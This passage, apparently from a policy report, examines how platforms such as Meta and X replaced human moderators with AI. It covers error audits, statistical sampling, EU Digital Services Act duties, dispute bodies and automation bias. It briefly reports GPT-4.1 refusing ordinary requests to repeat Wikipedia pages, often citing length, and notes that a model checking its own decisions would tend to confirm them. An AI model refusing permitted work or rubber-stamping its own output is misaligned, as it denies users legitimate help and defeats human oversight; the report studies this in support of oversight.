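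None of these tests used social media posts. A decision to keep or remove a post also has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree. A more useful measure, from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), is the share of cases where both models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases where at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each misjudge 9 of the same 100 posts, and 6 of those posts are misjudged by both. At least one model is then wrong on 12 posts, so the share is 6 out of 12, or 50%. If their mistakes were unrelated, it would be about 5%.

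Evidence from moderation is mixed. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that the three models it tested had the most trouble with posts that oppose hate, such as one calling people bigots for saying they hate gay people. If a second model with the same weakness checked the first one's decisions, it would approve the wrongful removal of such posts.

But models can also err in opposite directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three open models on hate speech. Mistral labelled 60% of the harmless tweets as hateful and Qwen 53%, while Zephyr tended to miss hateful ones. All three are far weaker than the models large platforms now use, so the size of these differences means little today, but they show that a second model can sometimes expose the first one's mistakes. To find out whether a particular pair can do this, a company would have to test it on posts people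 have already judged.

### How many decisions would people have to check?

An audit sample can reveal mistakes that every model shares. The number of decisions that people have to judge is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. Take the error rate of 8.7% from the earlier example, which happens to be close to the share of Meta's actions that turned out to be wrong. For a margin of one percentage point, n = 3.84 × 0.087 × 0.913 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,050. This number hardly changes whether the platform makes a million decisions or a billion.

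| What staff want to know | What people must judge |
|---|---|
| The overall error rate, within one point | About 3,050 decisions |
| The rate for each of 10 rules in each of 50 languages, within one point | About 1.5 million decisions |
| The same 500 rates, within three points | About 170,000 decisions |
| What 100 missed violations look like, if one post in 2,000 is one | About 200,000 posts |

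The work doubles if two people judge every post. But few companies would need to know all 500 error rates to within one percentage point. With a margin of three points, staff could still see that mistakes are twice as common in one language as in the others, and then take a larger sample in that language.

A one-point margin of error is also too wide for some purposes. In the earlier example, reviewers got 10% of cases wrong and the LLM 8.7%. If staff checked 3,050 separate decisions by each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.5 points, which is larger than the 1.3-point difference. To show a 13% reduction in errors, a company would therefore need larger samples or have to test people and AI on the same posts.

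Missed violations are harder to study because they are rare. If one post in 2,000 is a missed violation, a random sample of 3,050 posts will contain one or two on average. That rate, 0.05%, is close to the 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views that went to nudity. Finding 100 examples would require reviewing about 200,000 posts, and the estimated rate could still be off by about a fifth.

Dobi and colleagues explain how Pinterest reduces this work by using a model to guide the sampling. Its system picks suspicious posts more often, then gives each of them less weight in the final estimate to compensate. If 80% of missed violations were among the 5% of posts that a model scored as riskiest, one in 125 of those posts would be a missed violation, and staff would find 100 by checking 12,500. They would still have to sample from the other 95% of posts, because a new kind of violation might get a low score.

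### Combining AI labels with human ones

Small samples of human labels give imprecise estimates. In an example from *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), people found 73% of a system's answers acceptable, but with only 100 human labels, the figure could be narrowed only to between 65% and 82%. AI can label far more examples, but its labels may be consistently too strict or too lenient.

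Prediction-powered inference is a way to use both. People label a small random sample of n decisions, and a checking model labels the same sample plus a much larger one of N decisions. If 1 means that a decision was wrong and 0 that it was right, then

estimated error rate = average AI label + average of (human label − AI label)

The first average comes from the large sample and the second from the small one. Suppose the checking model marks 9.7% of the 100,000 decisions in the large sample as wrong. In the small sample, the share it marks as wrong is one percentage point higher than the share humans mark as wrong. The estimated share of wrong decisions is then 9.7% − 1% = 8.7%.

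*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the correction works because the model should have the same bias in both samples. The bias can be large. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), an LLM labelled 748 texts hateful that people had labelled not hateful, and made the opposite mistake 270 times. Its labels alone would have overstated the share of hateful texts by about six percentage points.

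How precise the estimate is depends on its variance:

variance = Var(AI label) ÷ N + Var(human label − AI label) ÷ n

AI labels are inexpensive, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. With human labels alone, the variance would be Var(human label) ÷ n. The method therefore saves labour when the difference between human and AI labels varies less than the human labels do. The next table applies this to the 8.7% error rate, assuming that AI labels are plentiful and that the checking model's estimate of the rate is one percentage point too high.

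| Share of decisions on which the checking model and people disagree | Human judgements needed for a one-point margin |
|---|---|
| No AI labels used | 3,050 |
| 2% | 760 |
| 4% | 1,530 |
| 8% | 3,070 |
| 10% | 3,840 |

A checking model that agrees with people 92% of the time saves people no work here, because software that called every decision correct would agree with them 91.3% of the time. If the moderation model were asked to check itself, it would call nearly every decision correct, because it will usually confirm what it has just decided. People would then have to do as much work as before.

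A refined version avoids the loss in the bottom row. It multiplies the AI labels by a number, λ, in both parts of the formula, so setting λ to zero ignores the AI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ its variance is no greater than with human labels alone. However, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal improvement when an LLM's preferences were weakly related to people's. If the AI labels carry no information, the same number of human labels is needed as without them, according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

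Newer methods reduce the work further by choosing which items people should label. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used three inexpensive current models to estimate how many news headlines in a collection were misinformation. Its method needed 616 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range of ten percentage points, compared with 742 for the best rival method. These methods need more labels than a single fixed survey would, but staff can check the results at any time without invalidating them. But more than half of the headlines were misinformation, so the test was much easier than looking for one bad post in 2,000.

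This approach estimates the error rate but doesn't identify which decisions were wrong. It also treats the human labels as correct, so hurried reviewers would make the estimate less accurate. A correction based on English posts may not hold for Amharic ones. Each language needs some human labels of its own, and these are most useful where people and AI disagree most.

### When the model changes

An error rate depends on the model and its instructions, so a company has to measure it again when either changes. Meta switched from Gemini to Muse Spark in 2026, so error rates measured with Gemini may no longer apply. One insider said there was not enough oversight for such a fast rollout of AI moderation, The Decoder reported.

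Two models can treat the same posts very differently. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (2026), four small open models judged the same 240,647 texts in German, English and Vietnamese. The strictest labelled 6.03% as hateful and the most lenient 0.19%. Gemini and Muse Spark are much more capable and probably differ less. But as *Beyond Hate* (2026) points out, models with similar accuracy can still differ in how many posts they wrongly remove and how many violations they miss.

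Retesting after a switch can require fairly little human review. Staff could run the old and new models on the same 100,000 random posts. Where the models agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those posts don't affect which model is more accurate. If the models disagreed on 3% of the posts, people would need to judge only those 3,000 to find out which did better. Sorting the disagreements by language and rule would also show who gained or lost from the switch. The comparison would miss mistakes that both models make, so it can't replace the audit sample.

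Decisions can also change without any announcement. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages. They ran the test about every two weeks in the summer of 2025 and recorded each refusal. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. The topic had only about ten pages, so the rise probably came from about four pages.

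A few days later, refusals rose for pages about abortion. To rule out chance, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the page "Abortion" another 100 times. It openly refused 88 times and avoided the request the other 12 times. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. OpenAI had announced no change on either subject, and the researchers could only guess at the reasons.

Refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article is different from removing a post, and GPT-4.1 often gave the length of the text as its reason. The results still matter to any platform that rents a model, because the platform's moderation decisions could change even if its staff change nothing. OpenAI's separate moderation tool was more stable, changing only when the company released a new version.

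A platform could run the same kind of test on itself, using a fixed set of posts that people have already judged. Staff would repeat it every week and after every update, and investigate when the model's answers changed. They would have to keep those posts out of the model's training data, or the model could learn the answers. They would also need to add new posts regularly, because older ones wouldn't show whether the model misreads new slang.

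## Who answers for a decision that no person made?

A company is as responsible for its AI's decisions as it was for its reviewers' decisions. But when it replaces those reviewers, it loses people who could explain a decision or refuse to approve one. Users in the EU have a legal right to be told the reasons for a decision, to file a complaint that software can't decide alone, and to have an outside body review the decision, although platforms don't have to follow that body's rulings. Users in the United States have almost none of these rights and depend on what companies choose to offer.

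### What accountability requires

A widely used definition of accountability comes from Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a boss, a court, a parliament or a professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as fines, bad publicity or a veto. An ombudsman who can't punish anyone still counts as a forum if others, such as a parliament, can act on the findings.

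By this definition, publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. X publishes the code of its AI note writer and xAI publishes Grok's instructions. That helps people who want to ask questions, but it doesn't oblige either company to answer them.

An AI model can't be held accountable for wrongly removing a post. It can generate reasons for the removal, but it has no job, money or reputation to lose. Someone else has to answer for it, but it is hard to say who because many people contributed, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Some people wrote the policy, others labelled the training data, and others chose the model or decided how accurate it had to be, but none of them made a decision about that post.

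Bovens considers it fairest to judge each person by their own contribution, but outsiders can rarely work out what that was. Courts and regulators therefore often hold the whole organisation responsible. That approach suits automated moderation, but Bovens's article is about public bodies, which owe the public an explanation. A private company usually owes outsiders one only if a law or contract requires it.

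| Case | Who had to explain a decision before | Who has to explain it now |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | The reviewer, to a supervisor; the company, where the law required it | The company, where the law requires it |
| Fact-checking partnerships (United States) | A named organisation, to readers, to Meta and to the IFCN | Nobody, for an individual note |
| Community Notes (X) | Nobody, for an individual note | X, for notes by its own program, but only where the law requires it |

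Accountability was weak when people moderated content. Users never learned who had judged their post, and a reviewer with six seconds per video could hardly have justified each decision. But a supervisor could still ask a reviewer why they had made a decision.

Fact-checking has lost more accountability than moderation has. Fact-checking organisations published their evidence under their own names, answered objections, and could lose their certification or their contract with Meta. A volunteer who writes a misleading note does not have to explain it to anyone.

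AI has arguably made responsibility clearer in Community Notes. Nobody could question thousands of volunteers, but one company now runs the program that writes half of the helpful notes. An AI writer also loses part of its quota when its notes fail, though no one has to explain what went wrong.

### Do the remaining reviewers take the blame?

People often blame an automated system's failure on the worker closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that worker to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the worker, however, protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

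One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and managers had left a troublesome pipe in service for weeks. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that they took the blame when others had at least as much control.

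Meta's remaining reviewers could end up in a similar position. If a reviewer on a depleted team rejects an appeal from a user whose account the AI wrongly disabled, Meta can say that a person checked the decision, even though that person chose neither the model nor the workload.

So far, though, Meta has tended to blame its software in public. In autumn 2026 its platforms restricted the American protest coalition No Kings, a Senate candidate in Florida and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. This spares the reviewers but leaves out who approved the system and what tests it had passed, so the greater danger here is that nobody takes the blame.

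Raters on Community Notes may fit the description better. In a post that Purnell cites, X introduced AI note writers with the slogan "Humans still in charge". If a false AI note appears, X can point to the volunteers who approved it. They could have rejected the note, so they share some responsibility. But they are unpaid, and they didn't choose the post, do the research or write the text.

### Meta's product risk reviews

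Meta has also automated much of a less visible kind of checking. Before it launched a new feature or changed an algorithm, employees used to assess whether the change could violate privacy, harm minors or spread false content. These employees were separate from the contractors who judged posts. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* describes internal documents that set out a 2025 plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

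Under the old system, a change could not reach billions of users until the risk assessors approved it. The new process has four steps:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases it gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them.
3. The team checks that it has met those requirements.
4. The team launches the product.

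A person reviews the project only in some cases, for example if it involves a new kind of risk or the team asks for a review.

The old reviewers were a forum in Bovens's full sense, because they could question the team, judge its answers and block the launch. In the new process the team, which is the actor being held to account, does much of the forum's job itself. It supplies the facts, decides in most cases whether to involve a person, and confirms its own compliance.

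Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy. Meta does evaluate them on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive expected the company to prevent fewer problems before they did damage. Another former employee said the change almost seemed "self-defeating", because outside scrutiny of Meta's new products regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously.

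Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audits automated decisions on projects that no person assesses. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

These accounts can both be true, since a project about teenagers may be a minor change to a button. Meta's defence depends on how reliably the system recognises risky projects, and the system relies on the team's own answers. Suppose that Meta plans 1,000 changes, of which 50 carry a serious risk. The system sends 100 changes to human reviewers, including 45 of the risky ones, and automatically approves the other 900, including the remaining five. If auditors recheck a random tenth of those 900, the chance that they pick at least one of the five is 1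 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the audit takes place after launch, the changes will already have reached users.

There is a good case for some automation. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work and that companies wanting both speed and quality will need more AI. She added that people have to check these systems. Experts who no longer have to read hundreds of trivial proposals could examine the serious ones more closely, if Meta keeps enough experts and the serious proposals reach them.

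The law limited how far Meta could automate its product reviews. Current and former employees said that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required Meta to review its products for privacy. An internal announcement said that decisions and oversight for the EU would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. This suggests that regulation affects which decisions a company leaves to people, although it doesn't show that the Irish reviews are better.

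### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) contains the most detailed duties. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU population visit each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission enforces these rules. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT to the list of search engines they cover, so at least one leading chatbot now has to meet them.

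| Subject | What a platform must do |
|---|---|
| Reasons (Article 17) | Tell users why it restricted their post or account, and whether it used automation |
| Complaints (Article 20) | Let users complain free of charge, and have qualified staff supervise the decisions, which can't rest solely on automation |
| Outside review (Article 21) | Cooperate in good faith with a certified dispute body |
| Published figures (Articles 15 and 42) | Report the accuracy and error rate of its automated tools and, if it is very large, give these figures and its moderation staffing by official EU language |
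| Risks and audits (Articles 34 to 37) | If very large, assess and reduce risks every year and before launching critical new functions, and pay for an independent audit |
| Research (Article 40) | If very large, give approved researchers access to data |

The Act allows an AI model to make the first decision alone. It requires people only once a user complains, and "supervise" is vague. A staff member who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour might satisfy a lenient reading of Article 20, but would be close to the position that Elish warns about. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users who are wrongly banned can often appeal only to more AI. If this happens to users in the EU, it is hard to reconcile with the Act.

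The duty to publish error rates by language partly fills the gaps in Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes. However, it doesn't require a comparison with human reviewers, and it covers only the EU's 24 official languages. That excludes Catalan, which some of the dismissed moderators in Barcelona worked in, as well as Arabic and Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak.

Few people can use everything that companies publish. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the yearly risk assessments and audits as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Their publication, Tech Policy Press, built a tool that lets AI assistants search the documents and cite the relevant pages. AI may strengthen accountability here by helping outsiders find what they need to ask about.

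### Enforcement up to December 2026

In December 2025, the Commission found for the first time that a company had broken the Act. It fined X €120 million over its blue check marks, its archive of adverts and its obstruction of researchers, but not over any moderation decision.

In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta made it unnecessarily hard to report illegal content. The case ended without a fine on 30 November 2026, when the Commission accepted binding promises from the company. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), Meta has four months to make its reporting tools reachable in two clicks, instead of the current 11 to 20. Users who appeal will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files.

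The text box may be the more important change. If users can't explain that a post was a quotation or a joke, whoever hears the appeal has little more information than the first decision-maker had. But a model could still read the explanation and reject the appeal, with only light human supervision. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and points out that they don't solve the problem of unjustified account bans.

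Three days later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that millions of scam adverts had been displayed billions of times in the EU. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk or learned from experience, even though the problem had remained largely unchanged through four annual risk reports. It listed better training and resources for human reviewers among the possible remedies.

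That suggestion matters because Meta presents catching scams as one of its AI's strengths. In March, it reported a 7% fall in views of adverts with scams and other serious violations. That figure may be accurate, but the fall could still be far too small to solve the problem. The finding doesn't show that replacing reviewers caused the failure, because the first of the four reports came before LLMs took over much of the review. Meta can now respond, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

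TikTok also faces a case. The European Commission's (2026) summary of its November news includes a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act.

### What the dispute bodies have found

In the EU, a user who loses an appeal to a platform can go to an outside dispute body. By September 2026 there were eleven, all free to users (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, 2026). One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. Where it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time, up from 59% in its previous report (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). The report's examples include satire that automated systems had removed and homophobic abuse that a platform had left up.

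The 74% shows that many decisions fail when someone outside the company examines them, even though users can complain to the platform first. It is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people bring the cases they feel most strongly about.

The system has two serious weaknesses. First, platforms often don't give reviewers the content they need. Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 items that were no longer public and received two. Meta has improved somewhat on suspended accounts, but users of all platforms still often can't get a meaningful result in such cases. Second, the rulings are not binding, so a user can win and remain banned. The centre says it is unclear how often platforms follow its rulings.

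A body that can't enforce its rulings can still be useful if companies or regulators learn from them, but there is little evidence that they do. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, May 2026) reported that the centre had found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases and had complained of striking, recurring problems.

The way dispute bodies are paid creates another difficulty. Sullivan and colleagues write that platforms bear the costs whichever side wins, and argue that the fees now reward the number of cases over the quality of decisions. A newer body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), says platforms will pay the costs of decisions that go against them. A body that earned money only from those decisions would have a reason to find against platforms. Paying it the same for either result removes that bias but still gives it a reason to rush.

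### Britain and the United States

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 focuses on illegal content and protecting children. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, a higher limit than the EU's. Platforms must have a complaints procedure, but the Act doesn't require a person to decide each complaint and has no equivalent of the EU's dispute bodies.

A platform has to reassess the risk of illegal content before it makes a significant change to how the service operates, and TikTok's replacement of hundreds of moderators in London could well qualify. Ofcom can demand that assessment and punish a company that fails to carry one out. The MPs who asked TikTok for its risk assessment couldn't fine the company for withholding it. They could criticise it in public, which is a consequence in Bovens's sense, but a mild one.

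The United States has no equivalent to the DSA. A law called Section 230 shields platforms from most liability for what users post and for removing posts in good faith. The Supreme Court has also indicated that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a platform's choices about which posts to display. Americans therefore have no general right to an explanation or a human decision when an LLM wrongly disables their account. The agreement with the FTC shows that a regulator can still impose checks on a company, but that agreement concerns privacy.

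### The case against European-style rules

Purnell, writing for R Street, argues that Community Notes exists because American law left X free to invent it. In Purnell's view, European rules treat correcting falsehoods as a matter of compliance and are based on the assumption that the most accurate information comes from government-approved arbiters. Community Notes relies on agreement between ordinary people with different views, and private AI writers are improving it without direction from any regulator.

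The free-speech argument holds even if fact-checkers are right, because officials who can penalise a platform for handling false claims badly can also push it to suppress speech they dislike. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials violate the First Amendment when they use regulatory power to coerce private companies in this way. Purnell adds that softer pressure distorts moderation too, because platforms that please the government do better than those that experiment.

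He also argues on practical grounds that without Section 230, a platform could be sued over every inaccurate note it displayed and every note it failed to display. He thinks fifty different state AI laws, with audits and risk assessments, would burden individual developers more than large companies. He would replace these laws with one federal framework based on transparency and performance.

The point about lawsuits is convincing, because no company would publish thousands of notes by strangers if it were liable for each one. But the DSA also protects platforms from liability for illegal posts they don't know about, so a law can require explanations without removing that protection.

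The claim that European rules would prevent such systems is weaker, because X has continued to show notes in the EU under the DSA. But Twitter invented the system before the DSA applied, and in 2023 the Commission opened an investigation that included the effectiveness of Community Notes. A company might be less willing to try something new if a regulator could later judge it inadequate.

The argument about small developers is weaker than it was. Purnell writes that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive AI writers, but also that the data can't show who operates these accounts. By June 2026, X's own program was writing most of the helpful notes. Politicians can also put pressure on platforms without a law like the EU's Digital Services Act, as Trump's threats against Zuckerberg showed.

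The objection applies much more to some parts of the DSA than to others. The danger Purnell describes is real when the Commission judges whether a platform has done enough about disinformation, because that comes close to judging speech. But duties to give users reasons, have a person consider their complaints and publish error rates don't tell a platform which posts to remove, and they are close to the transparency he favours.

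He also warns that companies apply strict European rules worldwide to avoid running separate systems. In several cases, however, Meta has treated Europe separately. It ended fact-checking partnerships in the United States while keeping them in Europe, planned different arrangements for European product reviews, and promised the easier reporting tools only to users in the EU.

### Can a company fund its own judge?

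Outside Europe, the Oversight Board is the closest thing Facebook and Instagram users have to an independent appeals body. Meta created it and funds it through a trust, so the company doesn't pay the members directly. Meta has agreed to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the Board's wider recommendations but can reject them.

The Board meets most of the conditions for a forum. It can question Meta, and in doing so has sometimes uncovered mistakes the company had missed, such as the lost guidance on Öcalan. The Board's co-chairs have also publicly set conditions for supporting Meta's AI, so the company's funding has not kept them silent.

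The Board decides only dozens of cases a year, while Meta's own figures imply hundreds of millions of wrongful removals in a single quarter. But AI could make each ruling more useful. Correcting one decision changes little when thousands of reviewers misunderstand a rule in different ways. If one model misapplies a rule everywhere, a single case can reveal the fault, and Meta can correct the model's instructions for all users. To do that, Meta has to look for similar mistakes, not just restore one post.

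The Board is weakest when it questions Meta's general plans. Meta began testing Community Notes in Latin America without having sent the report the Board had asked for. The Board could complain in public, but it could not stop the test or fine the company.

Meta also decides whether to keep paying. A board that relies on the company it oversees for future money might avoid confronting it, even if no one threatens the board's budget. Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the same trust and still overturns most of the decisions it can review, so company money doesn't make independent judgement impossible. But the centre is certified under EU law and platforms have a legal duty to cooperate with it, while the Oversight Board has only the powers that Meta agreed to give it.

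## How could people keep oversight of the AI that replaced them?

The most useful safeguard is a permanent group of trained people who judge random samples of decisions without seeing what the AI decided. About 190 reviewers could measure the error rate for ten rules in 50 languages every month, and about 40 could run a less detailed audit. Either would cost a small fraction of what a large platform saves by automating. To correct the mistakes these audits measure, a company also needs people who decide appeals, and it has to be willing to return to human review where the AI does worse than people. Meta has promised some of this, but outsiders can verify very little of it.

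### Do people just approve what the AI suggests?

Human oversight is worth little if people usually approve the AI's answer once they see it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias persists with new AI tools, although its strength seems to depend on the task, the software's design and whether people are accountable for their decisions.

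In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors. Half of the participants had to type in the right number whenever they rejected a figure. They let more errors through than the others but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. A bonus for the best performers made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

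In an experiment where everyone saw AI suggestions, participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of errors they could catch only by understanding the rules. That is a bad sign for moderation, where disputed decisions often depend on how someone interprets a rule. However, nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so the low figure may mean the rules were hard, not that people trusted the AI too much.

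A Google DeepMind study is a better test because some of its participants worked without AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The analysis focused on the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least certain. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than people who had no help. People who saw only its search results and quotations from sources did better than those without help when the AI was right (79% accuracy against 71%) and no worse when it was wrong.

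In a later round, when the participants had more experience, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate overall.

Trained reviewers may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the bias was much weaker among experts doing their real work. Beck's and Jain's teams also recruited online workers. Even a trained reviewer, though, has little chance to use their expertise with six seconds per video.

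The simplest remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer, which reduces over-reliance according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends that people give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the AI. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, agreeing was easier because only disagreeing took extra work. The company can then recheck a sample of the agreements to see whether reviewers are approving everything.

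### Testing people and AI side by side

Before dismissing any reviewers, a company could have them and the AI judge the same posts separately, with experts settling disagreements. It would publish in advance the standard the AI must meet to replace them. For example, the AI might take over enforcing a rule in one language only if it made no more wrongful removals and missed no more violations than the reviewers did. Human review would return if later audits found the AI's error rate three percentage points above the reviewers' old rate for two months in a row.

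This would expose a failure in a single language while the people who speak it still worked there. Meta runs its own comparisons, but it hasn't published a standard for switching to AI or said when it would switch back.

Organisers of AAAI-26, an AI research conference, ran a similar trial when they added AI reviews to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. They also found that the AI misread some equations and had trouble telling important problems from minor ones. These results come from 5,834 responses to an optional survey, so they measure opinions. To measure accuracy, a platform would also need to test its AI on posts for which experts had settled the right answers.

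The main drawback is that a trial delays the savings. If automation would save $1 billion a year, keeping all the reviewers for a three-month trial costs about $250 million. The company can reduce this cost by switching one rule or language at a time, as soon as the AI meets the standard for it.

The plan to switch back fails if nobody is left to do the work. A company would have to keep some reviewers on live cases in every language, which would use up part of the saving. The trial could also give misleading results, because reviewers who know that their jobs depend on it may work more carefully than usual.

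### How many people would a permanent audit need?

In a permanent audit, software would pick a random sample of the AI's decisions every month, including decisions to leave posts up. Trained reviewers would see each post, its context and the relevant rule, but not the AI's answer.

A company might prefer to have people check only the cases the AI is unsure about. This improves accuracy but misses mistakes the AI is more confident about, some of which a random sample would include. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI alone was right about 87.7% of sentences. Letting people decide the 280 it was least certain about raised this to 89.3%, or 91.3% if they also saw the AI's sources. But judging from the study's figures, more than half of the AI's mistakes, about 125 of 236, were among the sentences it was more confident about, which people would never have seen.

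Measuring the error rate for each of ten rules in each of 50 languages, to within one percentage point, takes about 1.5 million judgements. A reviewer who judges 400 posts a day, 20 days a month, gets through 8,000, so a monthly audit needs about 190 reviewers, or 380 if two people judge every post.

The figure of 400 posts a day is an assumption, which allows 72 seconds per post in an eight-hour day. Purnell's estimates for Community Notes imply about 40 ratings an hour, and at that pace the audit would need about 230 people. Participants in the DeepMind study managed between 13 and 25 sentences an hour, which would mean 370 to 720 people. Judging most posts is easier than checking a factual claim, but an audit of misinformation decisions could be that slow.

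Pooling small languages reduces the number of reviewers needed. If the company keeps separate figures for its ten largest languages and combines the other 40 into five groups of eight, it has to measure 150 error rates instead of 500, which takes about 57 reviewers.

A group's average error rate can hide poor performance in one language. If the AI gets 20% of decisions wrong in one language and 7.1% in each of seven others of equal size, the group's error rate is still 8.7%. Sampling all eight languages equally would help, since each would get about 380 judgements per rule. That is enough to tell 20% from 7%, but each language's error rate would have a margin of error of three or four percentage points.

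Reviewers can also check a larger share of the decisions that are likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI is unsure about a fifth of its decisions, and gets 30% of those wrong and about 3.4% of the rest. If reviewers take 39% of their sample from the unsure fifth, and the final estimate corrects for the oversampling, 2,140 judgements give as precise an estimate of the overall error rate as 3,050 chosen at random. However, the margin of error for the decisions the AI was confident about grows from 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points.

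| Monthly audit | Judgements | Reviewers | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 error rates, within one point | 1.5 million | 190 | Nothing |
| The same, checking more doubtful decisions | 1.07 million | 134 | Some precision on confident decisions |
| 40 small languages pooled into five groups | 458,000 | 57 | Precise rates for each small language |
| Pooling and checking more doubtful decisions | 321,000 | 40 | Precision on both |
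| 500 error rates, within three points | 170,000 | 21 | The ability to see differences below about four points |

In practice, the company would probably need more than 21 people to cover 50 languages. It would want at least two speakers of each language so that it could compare their judgements, and might therefore need up to 100 people, many of them part-time.

A company like Meta could afford even the largest version. Levi and colleagues' professional reviewers cost about 65 cents a video, so 1.5 million judgements a month would cost about $12 million a year at that rate. If two people judged every post and each judgement cost twice as much, the total would be about $47 million a year, still a small part of the billions that Meta reportedly saves.

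An audit can still fail if its reviewers are rushed or if managers ignore the results. It also measures whether the AI follows the rules, so it won't reveal a bad rule unless reviewers can report that too. Reviewers who judge random samples also keep seeing ordinary posts, which should help them stay good at the work.

### Which decisions should people still make?

An audit doesn't help someone who has just lost an account by mistake, so people could decide appeals and approve certain decisions in advance, such as restricting a candidate's account during an election.

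Meta accepted a limited version of this in Brazil in October 2026, after President Lula's campaign accused it of restricting his posts. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay a daily fine of about $98,000. Wallace reports that Meta's response included having people review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Prosecutors told the court that Meta still hadn't fully explained how its AI treated content about each candidate.

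A review after two hours can come too late. On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition for about 90 minutes at the height of its day of protest. A review two hours later would have come after the account was visible again. For accounts like this one, a person would have to approve any restriction before it took effect. Meta eventually attributed the suspension to its network security systems, so the requirement would have to cover security measures as well as moderation.

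Having people review appeals need not take an enormous staff. YouTube users appealed about 325,000 video removals in the second quarter of 2020. If each reviewer decided 100 appeals a day, about 54 people could have handled them. Appeals about comments and accounts would add to that, and more people would probably appeal if they expected a person to review their case.

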